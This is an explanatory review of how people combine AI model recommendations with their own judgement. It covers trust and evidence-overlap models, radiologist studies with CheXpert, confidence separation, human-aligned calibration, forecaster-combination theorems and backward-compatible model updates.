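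Higher stated confidence can even make people less likely to accept a recommendation, the opposite of what the rule predicts. In the lie-detection study *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people departed further from the model's judgement the more confident it was, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. They tended to overrate their own ability to spot lies, which would raise their threshold for accepting but could not by itself make them resist more as confidence rose. The study also suggests that people were reluctant to accuse someone of lying, which the payoff table does not account for.

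Finally, the rule does not let people combine the recommendation with their own judgement. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan might treat a recommendation with 70% confidence as one more piece of evidence, and the model's accuracy below the threshold would then have some value. Bansal and colleagues expect people to do this but leave modelling it to later work. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* models it as a weighted sum of the person's own evidence and the machine's.

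## How trust and shared evidence set the weight a person gives the model

When a radiologist treats a model's recommendation as further evidence, how far it should move her depends on how much it adds to what she already knows. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues work out the right adjustment for yes-or-no questions, and then what happens to joint accuracy when people make the wrong one. (Two letters change their meaning in this section: λ, which was the cost of effort, is now overlap, and β, which was the cost of an error, is now trust.)

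### Evidence as a collection of cues

The theory treats evidence as a collection of *cues*, small pieces of information about the answer. On a chest X-ray, one cue might be the shape of a shadow and another its resemblance to earlier cases. The person and the model each have some of the cues, and they may share a few or many. Cues point towards the truth on average, but any one can mislead.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. It is positive when the evidence favours yes and negative when it favours no. Because it is a logarithm, the strengths of independent pieces of evidence add up.

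Suppose that yes and no start out equally likely, as the theory assumes, and that a doctor's evidence makes her 80% sure of yes, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a model is also 80% sure, from independent evidence, she should multiply the odds (or add their logarithms) to get 16 to 1, which is 94%. If the model relied on exactly the evidence she already had, she should stay at 80%. *Correlation neglect* means treating shared evidence as independent, which would leave her 94% sure in the second case too.

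*Capability*, written τ, measures how informative all of someone's cues are together. It is the average amount by which their log-likelihood ratio favours the true answer, and it grows in proportion to the number of cues. A person or model that answers from its own evidence is right with probability

accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A capability of 0 gives 50% accuracy, 1 gives 76.0% and 2 gives 84.1%. The person's capability is τ_H and the model's is τ_A.

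*Overlap*, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. It doesn't necessarily fall as models improve. If a larger model uses more cues drawn at random from the same pool, its expected overlap with a doctor is still the share of the pool that she has. A doctor who has 60% of the available cues will already have about 60% of the cues any such model uses.

### How the person combines the two

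Two more quantities describe the person. *Awareness*, α, is how much of the overlap she takes into account. She acts as if the overlap were αλ, so an α of 1 means she perceives it correctly and an α of 0 means she ignores it, which is complete correlation neglect. *Trust*, β, multiplies the weight she would otherwise give the model's evidence. A β of 1 leaves that weight unchanged, and a lower β reduces it.

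She answers yes if this sum is positive:

w_H × (her log-likelihood ratio) + w_A × (the model's log-likelihood ratio)

The weights are

w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

A person who ignores overlap has α = 0, so she gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the model's a weight of β. A fully rational person has α = 1 and β = 1. If she and the model are equally capable, she gives each a weight of 1 / (1 + λ), which is less than 1 because their evidence partly overlaps. She gives the model's evidence no weight if she already has all of its cues, and her own no weight if the model has all of hers.

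Trust in this sense differs from an opinion about how good the model is. A calibrated model with little evidence gives probabilities close to 50%, so its log-likelihood ratios are already small and need no further discount. Kong and colleagues show that a person's beliefs about the model's capability should not affect the weight she gives such a probability, as long as she believes it is calibrated and independent of her own evidence. A person with a β below 1 therefore acts as though the model's probabilities were too extreme.

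Joint accuracy follows from the weights:

joint accuracy = Φ(r), where r = (w_Hτ_H + w_Aτ_A) / √(2(w_H²τ_H + w_A²τ_A + 2w_Hw_Aλτ_A))

The top of the fraction is how strongly the weighted evidence favours the truth on average, and the bottom is how much it varies by chance. The last term under the square root is the extra variation from counting shared cues twice.

### How double counting makes advice harmful

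In an invented example, a doctor has 100 cues and a capability of 1, so she is right 76.0% of the time when working alone. A model has 40 equally informative cues and a capability of 0.4, so it is right 67.3% of the time. The doctor ignores overlap and has a trust of 1, so she simply adds the model's evidence to her own.

If the overlap is 0.3, the doctor already has 12 of the model's 40 cues, so she counts those 12 twice and another 116 once. If the overlap is 0.9, she counts 36 cues twice and 68 once. In both cases, the average push towards the truth rises by 40%, because she has added 40 cues to her own 100. But the chance variation rises too, and a cue counted twice contributes four times as much variance as a cue counted once. The total variance, which was 100 units for her own cues, becomes 116 + 4 × 12 = 164 at an overlap of 0.3 and 68 + 4 × 36 = 212 at 0.9. The spread is the square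 root of the variance, so it grows by 28% and 46% respectively. At an overlap of 0.3, the push grows more than the spread, and joint accuracy rises to 78.0%. At 0.9 it grows less, and joint accuracy falls to 75.2%, below what the doctor achieves alone.

In the lost cases, the 36 shared cues lean towards yes, but the doctor's other 64 lean slightly more strongly towards no, so she correctly concludes that the answer is no. The model, which has almost no other cues besides the shared ones, recommends yes. She then counts the shared cues a second time and switches to yes.

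A fully rational doctor would reach 78.1% at the lower overlap and 76.1% at the higher one. She cannot lose on average by seeing a recommendation, because she could always give it no weight and do as well as before. She could also copy it every time, so she never does worse than the model either. In this theory she does strictly better than both unless one side's cues include all of the other's. (Even she cannot count each cue exactly once, since she sees only the model's total. With a list of its cues she could reach 78.8% and 76.5%.)

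*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier version of the theory, without trust, and expresses the same point as a subtraction. The benefit of advice is the value of the model's new information to someone who uses it perfectly, minus a penalty for how the person actually uses it. That value is never negative, so advice does harm only when the penalty exceeds it. The argument leaves out the time it takes to read the advice.

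### Where the person alone, the model alone and the two together do best

For people who ignore overlap, Kong and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which each arrangement is the most accurate.

*Impairment*, where the person does best alone, requires an overlap above 1 − β/2 and a model whose capability is below

τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

In the example with an overlap of 0.9, this threshold is 1 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.8. As a check, setting τ_A = 0.8 in the accuracy formula gives an r of 1.8 / √6.48, or 0.707, which is exactly the value for the doctor alone.

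*Automation*, where the model does best alone, begins when the model's capability exceeds

τ_H × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

Complementarity occurs between the two thresholds. The next table expresses the thresholds as model accuracy for the doctor who is right 76.0% of the time alone. The table is again an illustration, but the lower trust value, 0.285, is what Kong and colleagues estimated for real users.

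| Overlap | Trust | Doctor alone is best | Joint decision is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | never | up to 86.2% | above 86.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.285 | never | up to 80.4% | above 80.4% |
| 0.9 | 1 | below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | above 76.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.285 | below 65.0% | 65.0% to 76.4% | above 76.4% |

High overlap narrows the range of model performance in which the doctor and the model together decide better than either would alone. At an overlap of 0.9 and a trust of 1, this happens only if the model is almost exactly as good as the doctor.

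In the impairment region, improving the model can lower joint accuracy. With the same overlap and trust, raising the model's accuracy from 59% to 65% lowers joint accuracy from 75.4% to 75.1%. The weaker model's predictions all have such low confidence that they seldom change the doctor's mind. The better model's predictions have enough confidence to change it more often, but they still add very little to what she already knows. Further improvement raises joint accuracy again. The harm is under one percentage point throughout, so a small study would probably miss it.

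Automation has a different cause. As the model acquires more cues, it shares more of the doctor's, and she should give her own separate judgement less weight. A doctor who ignores this overlap never reduces that weight, so for any overlap above zero, a sufficiently capable model will do better without her. A rational doctor would never worsen the model's performance. This conclusion assumes that the doctor doesn't learn and that the two answers are equally likely beforehand. However, Kong and colleagues prove that with unequal odds, as for a rare disease, every case of impairment or automation remains one, and the region of complementarity can only shrink.

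### Whether people should trust the model more

The table shows that lowering trust can help or hurt, depending on the overlap. At an overlap of 0.9, lowering trust from 1 to 0.285 protects the doctor from most of the weak models that would have harmed her, because giving the model's evidence less weight also reduces double counting. At an overlap of 0.3, the same reduction in trust leads her to make too little use of what the model adds, so a model with 81% accuracy already does better alone than she does with its help.

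To separate the two mistakes, Kong and colleagues split the accuracy a person loses, compared with a rational person, into two parts. The *correlation-neglect cost* is the accuracy she would still lose if her trust were 1. The *undertrust cost* is the accuracy she would gain by raising her trust to 1 while her awareness stayed the same. The two always add up to the total loss. The values below are for the doctor in the illustration, who ignores overlap and has a trust of 0.285, with the weak model from before and a strong one of capability 2.

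| | Weak model, overlap 0.3 | Weak model, overlap 0.9 | Strong model, overlap 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Model alone | 67.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Joint, trust 0.285 | 77.4% | 76.1% | 81.7% |
| Joint, trust 1 | 78.0% | 75.2% | 85.0% |
| Joint, fully rational | 78.1% | 76.1% | 85.3% |
| Correlation-neglect cost (points) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Undertrust cost (points) | 0.7 | −0.9 | 3.2 |

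With the strong model, raising trust to 1 recovers nearly all the lost accuracy and changes the case from automation to complementarity. With the weak model at high overlap, the doctor is more accurate when she undertrusts the model, so a training course that persuaded her to trust it fully would make her less accurate. Kong and colleagues prove that undertrust never improves accuracy when the model is at least as capable as the person, but they give no such guarantee for weaker models.

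Their proof also yields the best trust for someone who ignores overlap completely:

best β = (1 − λ) / (1 − λτ_A/τ_H)

This value is 0.80 for the first column of the table, 0.16 for the second and 1.75 for the third. It is below 1 when the model is less capable than the person and above 1 when the model is more capable. At this value, she makes the same yes-or-no decisions as a fully rational person because those decisions depend only on the ratio of the two weights, but her stated confidence would still be wrong.

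The right level of trust therefore depends on the model and on what the person already knows, so advice to raise trust, or to set it at 1, is too simple. A doctor who uses a strong model for one task and a weak one for another would need a different level of trust for each. A hospital that cannot estimate how much evidence the doctors and the model share can at least compare their accuracy. If the model is clearly more accurate, encouraging doctors to rely on it more is likely to help.

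### How much weight people gave two chatbots

Kong and colleagues estimated trust from ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after consulting one of two 2024 chatbots, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They inferred the strength of each worker's evidence from her stated confidence, and the strength of the chatbot's from how often it answered the same question correctly in about 50 attempts. They then found the weights that best predicted whether final answers were right, and solved the equations above for trust. Their estimate was 0.285, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.32, so workers gave the chatbots' evidence a little more than a quarter of the rational weight. A second method gave 0.254.

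The estimate probably overstates how unreasonable the workers were, because they saw one conversation, not the chatbot's record over 50 attempts. In about 62% of cases, the chatbot was right every time or wrong every time. Such a record implies infinitely strong evidence, so Kong and colleagues had to cap its strength, and the estimate ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on the cap. Workers can hardly give full weight to a near-certainty they haven't been shown, so some of what the theory counts as low trust may be a lack of information.

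The workers' estimated trust in the chatbots was far below 1. To see what better trust would achieve, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for the questions on which the worker and the chatbot disagreed. It picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the chatbot's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule picked the chatbot's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. This raised joint accuracy over all questions by 2.6 percentage points, almost to the level of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule lowered joint accuracy by 1.4 points, apparently because the workers had read Llama's answers and could judge whether the reasoning made sense, which helped more than the rule's better calibration.

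Awareness of overlap is much harder to estimate from the same data. In principle, two models are enough to measure it, because someone who is aware of overlap gives less weight to evidence she has seen before, while someone who is unaware treats both models alike. But by the more direct method, the overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. At such low values, even a fully aware person would give the two chatbots weights within a few per cent of each other, and small measurement errors can hide that difference. The more direct method put awareness at 1, the highest possible value, while the other method put it at 0.315. The other method also gave higher estimates of overlap, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, which reverses the order of the two models.

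Kong and colleagues reject complete correlation neglect, mainly because fixing awareness at zero makes the fit 141 times worse. But the comparison is lopsided, because the full theory has four adjustable numbers to match four estimated weights, while the version with awareness fixed at zero has only one, trust.

Overlap was about 0.20 for mathematics, where people and chatbots may use the same standard procedures. It was 0.04 for physics and zero for moral questions. All are far below 0.86, the overlap at which impairment becomes possible for someone with a trust of 0.285. ChatBench therefore supports the theory's account of undertrust, but it cannot test whether double counting makes people perform worse than they would alone.

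### Radiologists who share the X-ray with the model

Overlap should be higher when a person and a model work from the same image. The main evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first released as a working paper in July 2023 and revised since. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients, with and without two kinds of help: the patient's clinical history, and probabilities from CheXpert, a 2019 model that uses only the image. They judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

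CheXpert separated sick from healthy patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its probabilities shrank the average gap between their estimates and CheXpert's by 18%, but their assessments did not improve on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Clinical history, which CheXpert lacked, reduced their error by 4%. CheXpert's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when they gave it an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, and harmed the assessments of those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

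To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared several accounts of how the radiologists updated their beliefs, using the 68 radiologists who assessed the same patients with and without the model. In the account that fitted best, the radiologists treated the model's evidence and their own as independent, giving a weight of 0.26 to the model's and 0.88 to their own. The 0.26 is close to the ChatBench estimate, but the weight on the model's evidence rises to 0.53 in the version where radiologists allow fully for shared evidence, which fitted much worse.

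Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who gives the model too little weight still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. Whenever the advice changes her decision, she makes the one a rational person would have made. Ignoring shared evidence, however, can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a condition, that she is 60% sure this patient has it, and that the model gives a probability of 30%. If she treats the model's figure as independent evidence, she becomes more than 60% sure, because 30% is three times the usual rate. But the model was looking at the same suspicious X-ray. If the model usually gives a higher figure for X-rays that worry a radiologist this much, 30% should make her less sure.

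Agarwal and colleagues found correlation neglect in the radiologists' assessments. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although the rational response was to lower them. The researchers then grouped the assessments by how correlation neglect would affect each one. In the 22.5% where it would move the estimate in the wrong direction, seeing the model's probability increased the radiologists' error. In the 25.1% where it would move the estimate in the right direction, and by no more than it should, the error fell. In the rest, where the theory makes no clear prediction, the error rose slightly.

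These results count against simply raising trust in a model, even one that is better than most of its users. Giving the model more weight would help where radiologists moved the right way but not far enough, but it would increase the error where they moved the wrong way, and nobody has tested which effect would be larger. Teaching radiologists to recognize when the model is repeating what they have already seen might do more good, but the experiment did not test that. The radiologists had studied fifty examples of CheXpert's output before they began, so a short introduction is evidently not enough to prevent these errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, as long as the errors persist, most cases should go either to the model or to a radiologist who does not see its advice.

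### Whether one weight can describe a person

The theory uses a single trust weight for each person, and the radiology study mostly uses one for the whole group. Later work suggests that the weight varies by case, by person and over time.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the probability that someone in a photograph was over 21, then showed them a model's prediction ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21") and let them revise their estimates. Across 60,252 revisions, people moved most when the prediction contradicted a belief they had held with near-certainty, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident belief. If they had put a fixed weight on the log-likelihood ratio, people who started near 50% would have moved most. Evidence that doubles the odds, for example, moves a 50%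 belief to 67% but a 5% belief only to about 10%. Two rules designed for advice of unknown reliability predicted the average revisions better than the fixed-weight rule that Agarwal and colleagues had chosen, even when that rule also allowed for correlation neglect.

This matters for joint accuracy because advice changes a yes-or-no decision only when it contradicts the person. If people give contradicting advice more weight than confirming advice, averaging the two will understate how easily the model can overturn a confident and correct answer. However, the radiologists saw a probability, while the participants saw only a verdict and so could not tell whether the model's evidence was strong or weak.

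Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data on all 227 radiologists to see who gained from CheXpert's advice. Average accuracy over 15 kinds of finding rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy better gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration, which is as large as the average gain. This fits the theory, since a person who misjudges the strength of her own evidence will combine it badly with anyone else's. But the association was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks, including one with a different measure of calibration, and it does not show that training radiologists in calibration would help.

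Trust can also grow with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced a model that flags pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). The radiologists rejected 30% of the model's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of them, and others almost none. Patient mortality did not change. The drop in rejections may reflect experience with the model's mistakes or simply habit, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

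## Why equally accurate models can produce different joint results

Trust and overlap describe how one person uses one model. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate models also needs to know which one its doctors can use better. A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s gives part of the answer.

Blackwell considered one source of information more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by hiding part of it or adding random noise, without knowing the truth. He proved that this holds exactly when every rational user does at least as well with the first source as with the second, whatever the decision and however harmful each kind of error is. A surgeon who operates at a 5% risk of cancer and one who waits for 40% would both do at least as well with the more informative model as with the other.

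A model's accuracy alone does not determine how accurate a person will be when using it. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for three calibrated models. The person is right on 75% of cases at every level of model confidence. She takes the model's answer when it is more likely to be right than hers, and otherwise keeps her own.

| | Model's confidence | Model accuracy | Joint accuracy |
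|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 80% on every case | 80% | 80% |
| Sharp model | 98% on half the cases, 62% on the rest | 80% | 86.5% |
| Weaker sharp model | 98% on half the cases, 52% on the rest | 75% | 86.5% |

With the flat model, she can only copy every answer. With the sharp model, she copies the half of the answers that are right 98% of the time, and on the rest she uses her own judgement and is right 75% of the time. Hiding the sharp model's confidence would turn it into the flat model, so by Blackwell's theorem no rational user can be worse off with the sharp one.

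The weaker sharp model is less accurate than the flat model but helps this person more. Someone who could only guess would copy either model every time, and would do better with the flat one. Neither model is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense, so which is better depends on the user. Blackwell's theorem also assumes that users know what each output means and act on it perfectly, which is easier with some models than with others.

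### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

The sharp model helps because its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity and measures it by AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.5 for the flat model and 0.78 for the sharp one. Rescaling a model's confidences can often repair its calibration, as it did for ADNEX, but it leaves them in the same order. Raising the AUC usually requires a different model or different training.

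Their formula for joint accuracy assumes a person who is right with the same probability, h, on every case and who knows how often the model is right at each level of confidence. She switches to the model's answer once it is at least as likely to be right as her own, which is the accept-or-solve rule without the cost of effort. The log-odds of the model's confidence follow one bell curve for its right answers and another for its wrong ones, with centres d standard deviations apart. If the model's accuracy is m, then

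joint accuracy = h[mΦ(r) + (1 − m)Φ(r + d)] + m[1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit(h) − logit(m)) / d − d/2

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x), and AUC = Φ(d/√2). Φ(r) is the share of the model's right answers that fall below the switching point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term therefore covers the cases that the person answers herself, and the second covers the right answers she takes from the model.

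For a person who is right 75% of the time, the formula gives these joint accuracies:

| Model accuracy | AUC 0.5 | AUC 0.75 | AUC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 88.7% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 80.1% | 85.3% |

A model with 70% accuracy and an AUC of 0.9 is more useful to the decision-maker than one with 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.75. If she knows almost nothing about the task, however, the more accurate model is better, because she should then copy every answer and only the model's accuracy matters.

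Li and Steyvers tested the prediction on 110 people, who watched coloured dots scroll past for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person answered, saw the answer and confidence of one of five models, and could then revise their own answer. The last column below shows the formula's prediction with h set to each group's average accuracy before advice.

| Model accuracy | AUC | People alone | Joint | Formula |
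|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The model in the last row was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, but its help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. They did as well as people whose model was 11 points more accurate. The results are close to the formula's predictions, though people could in principle have done better than it predicts by also noticing when they themselves were sure.

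Participants had favourable conditions for judging the model's confidence, because they learned the right answer after each of 100 trials. People using real models may also seldom have to choose between accuracy and separation. Across 102 variants of open language models answering reading-comprehension questions, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC, so the more accurate models usually separated better too. A few versions of Llama were exceptions, with low accuracy and high AUC.

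### Whether the model's confidence fits the person's own

AUC treats all cases alike, but a doctor considers the model's confidence together with her own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that if a sensible doctor would treat a patient when she and the model are both 70% confident that treatment will help, she would also treat when both are 80% confident. This behavior is safe if the model is *aligned* with her, meaning that whenever her confidence and the model's are both at least as high for one group of patients as for another, treatment helps at least as often in the first group.

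Calibration does not guarantee this. In the following illustration, each cell contains 100 patients and shows how many would benefit from treatment.

| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 60 | 30 |
| Doctor is fairly confident | 20 | 90 |

The model is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients in the first column would benefit and 120 of the 200 in the second. The doctor's confidence is also a useful guide, since treatment would help 45% of the patients she is doubtful about and 55% of the others. The most accurate policy is to treat the top-left and bottom-right groups, which is right for 75% of patients. But a doctor following it would treat a patient when her confidence and the model's probability were both low, and refuse to treat the same patient if the model's probability rose. A sensible doctor would be unlikely to discover this policy. The best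 she can do without breaking her habit is to treat only the bottom-right group, which is right for 70%.

The problem arises because the model's 40% is correct on average over all the patients who receive it, but the doctor's information divides them into two groups, and 40% is wrong for both. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such situations exist, including some where the model's probabilities are exactly right given its inputs.

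They also prove that if a model is perfectly aligned, some sensible policy is the best possible. If the worst violation of alignment has size α, some sensible policy comes within 2.5α of the best possible accuracy. This guarantee is weak. The worst violation in the table is 0.4 (60% in the top-left group against 20% in the bottom-left), which allows a loss of up to 100 percentage points, while the actual loss is five.

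Their remedy is to recalibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. For the doubtful patients in the illustration, the model would then give 60% instead of 40%, and 30% instead of 60%. If the doctor treated whenever the new figure was above 50%, she would reach the full 75%. She would have to state her confidence first, because the figure she sees depends on it.

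Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the effect in existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and strangers' incomes. The city photographs had the best alignment, and they were the only task where people with the model's help separated yes from no better than the model alone. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

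*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that deliberately varied alignment. In it, 703 people played a card game. In each round, the computer picked one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile and guessed the colour of the picked card. The player then saw a model's estimate of the probability that the card was red, and could change the guess.

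Three groups of players had the same perfectly calibrated model but saw differently chosen cards. In the group with the worst alignment, the game showed too few red cards when red was more common than the model's probability implied, and too many when it was less common, so players were less confident in red where red was more likely. The largest violation of alignment was 0.20 in this group, and 0.10 and 0.06 in the other two.

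The study measured success by how often a player's final guess was the pile's more common colour. In rounds where the first guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups ended with the right guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but with the model recalibrated for each level of players' confidence. This recalibration cut the worst violation to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about two points.

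The smaller figure is probably the better estimate of what a developer could gain by improving alignment. In the 15-point comparison, the players' own evidence differed between groups, and the model contradicted players' wrong first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of where the model's mistakes fall. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also note that the best result a sensible player could have reached hardly differed between the groups.

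Alignment may matter more for how quickly people learn to use a model. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, compare what someone has to learn with and without it. If a doctor has four levels of confidence and the model has ten, a doctor who can't assume the model is aligned has to learn the best decision for each of 40 combinations. If the model is aligned, she only has to learn four thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence, and should say yes whenever the model's probability is above the threshold for her level.

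*Regret* is the total utility lost over T decisions while learning, compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let H and B be the numbers of confidence levels that the person and the model use. Without alignment, there are always situations in which regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps its growth to √(H × T × log T), however many levels the model uses.

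The tests replayed data from the card game and the four earlier tasks to computer learners rather than people. Learners that looked for thresholds lost less than one that learned each combination separately, even for the worst-aligned card group. The thresholds needed only a weaker condition, that among cases where the person is equally confident, a higher probability from the model means a higher chance of yes. The exception was the income-guessing task, where this condition often failed. The theory also assumes that the learner finds out the correct answer after every decision, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

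### Where the model's mistakes fall

A doctor and a model can both be calibrated and still mislead anyone who combines their probabilities. The following illustration has 100 patients.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Model's probability of illness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | all ill |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | all healthy |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | all healthy |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | all ill |

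The doctor and the model are each calibrated, since 60 of the 75 patients given an 80% chance of illness are ill, as are 10 of the 25 given 40%. Each is also right about 75 of the 100 patients. Two seemingly reasonable ways of combining their predictions are right about only 60 patients, fewer than either the doctor or the model alone. One sides with whichever is more confident when they disagree, and the other averages the two probabilities. Both do worse because they call all 30 disputed patients ill.

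Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that a fixed rule for combining the probabilities of two or more calibrated forecasters will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worst forecaster unless it always follows the same one. The only real exception is that the rule may follow another forecaster who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy, and to rules that use neither randomness nor information about how the forecasts relate to each other.

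For any other rule, the proof constructs a situation in which that rule fails. This is possible because calibration describes each forecaster separately. In the table, the doctor's 80% forecasts are right on average, but none of the patients to whom she gives 80% and the model gives 40% are ill. Even a calibrated 95% forecast could be badly wrong among the cases where the model disagrees. Only certain forecasts avoid this problem, because if everyone she calls certainly ill is ill, that remains true whatever the model predicts.

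The theorem does not rule out complementarity. A rule that called every disputed patient healthy would be right about 90 patients in the table, although it would fail on other sets of patients. Someone who knows how the doctor's and the model's mistakes are related can therefore choose a good rule, and Peng and colleagues suggest learning this relationship from past cases that record both forecasts and the truth. Independent mistakes would also help, but nobody can assume independence when a doctor and a model examine the same scan. Without such records, a cautious hospital could let either the doctor or the model make the decisions and have the other overrule only obvious errors.

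Errors that coincide also limit how much anyone can gain by choosing between the person's answer and the model's. If both have accuracy a, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the proportion of cases in which exactly one is right is 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). When both are 80% accurate, this proportion is 32% at a correlation of 0, 16% at 0.5 and 6.4% at 0.8. Someone who always picked the right answer in these cases would reach an overall accuracy of 96%, 88% and 83.2% respectively. Shared evidence is one reason errors coincide.

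*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a correlation above which no rule based on a person's and a model's answers and confidence could outperform the better of the two. The paper compares this threshold with data from people and models classifying distorted photographs. Among 2,153 person-model pairs below the threshold, combining their answers improved on the better of the two by an average of 4.2%. Among 1,847 pairs above it, the gain was 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

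The direction of this result is plausible, but a hospital should not rely on the threshold. The formula holds only when both partners are barely better than chance. For two partners with the same accuracy, a, it gives a²/(1 − a), which exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, once accuracy passes about 62%. At 80% accuracy it gives 3.2, but Guo and colleagues report a limit of 0.8. They also report 4,000 pairs, although 145 people and 20 models can form only 2,900.

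### Whether people can predict the mistakes

Doctors who have used a model for years may know where it fails without relying on its confidence. An update can make this knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She keeps trusting it for them and makes worse decisions for some of them.

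To test this, they built a game in which a model called Marvin labels objects as defective or not. The true labels are random, so players cannot learn to label the objects themselves, but they can learn where Marvin fails. It might always be wrong about blue squares, for example. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. Players can also choose to have the correct label computed, which earns nothing. Since Marvin starts out 80% accurate, players who always accept its labels break even on average, and they make money only by learning when not to accept them.

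After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the new version made no new mistakes. It might, for example, fail only on *small* blue squares. These players earned more than they would have without an update. For another group, the new version mislabelled objects that the old version had labelled correctly. These players did worse than with the less accurate old version because they had to relearn where to trust it.

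A player who knows exactly where the old version fails accepts 80% of its labels, all of them right, and earns an average of 3.2 cents a round. Once she has learned where the new version fails, she can earn 3.4 cents. But if all the new version's mistakes are new and she still accepts every label except those for blue squares, she accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones in every 100 rounds, which earns 0.2 cents a round. Each round played with the old expectations earns her 3 cents less than she made with the old version, and she needs 15 rounds with the new knowledge to make up the difference. An incompatible update may therefore increase total earnings if the model stays in use long enough, but frequent updates could prevent users from ever recovering their losses.

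Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. They trained models on 200 cases and then on 5,000, using records of reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training sets produced better models every time, but the compatibility scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76. They then added a penalty for new mistakes to the training objective, which in effect gives more weight to cases that the old model got right. Some compatibility could be gained with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a much larger loss.

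### Whether the model should agree with people or correct them

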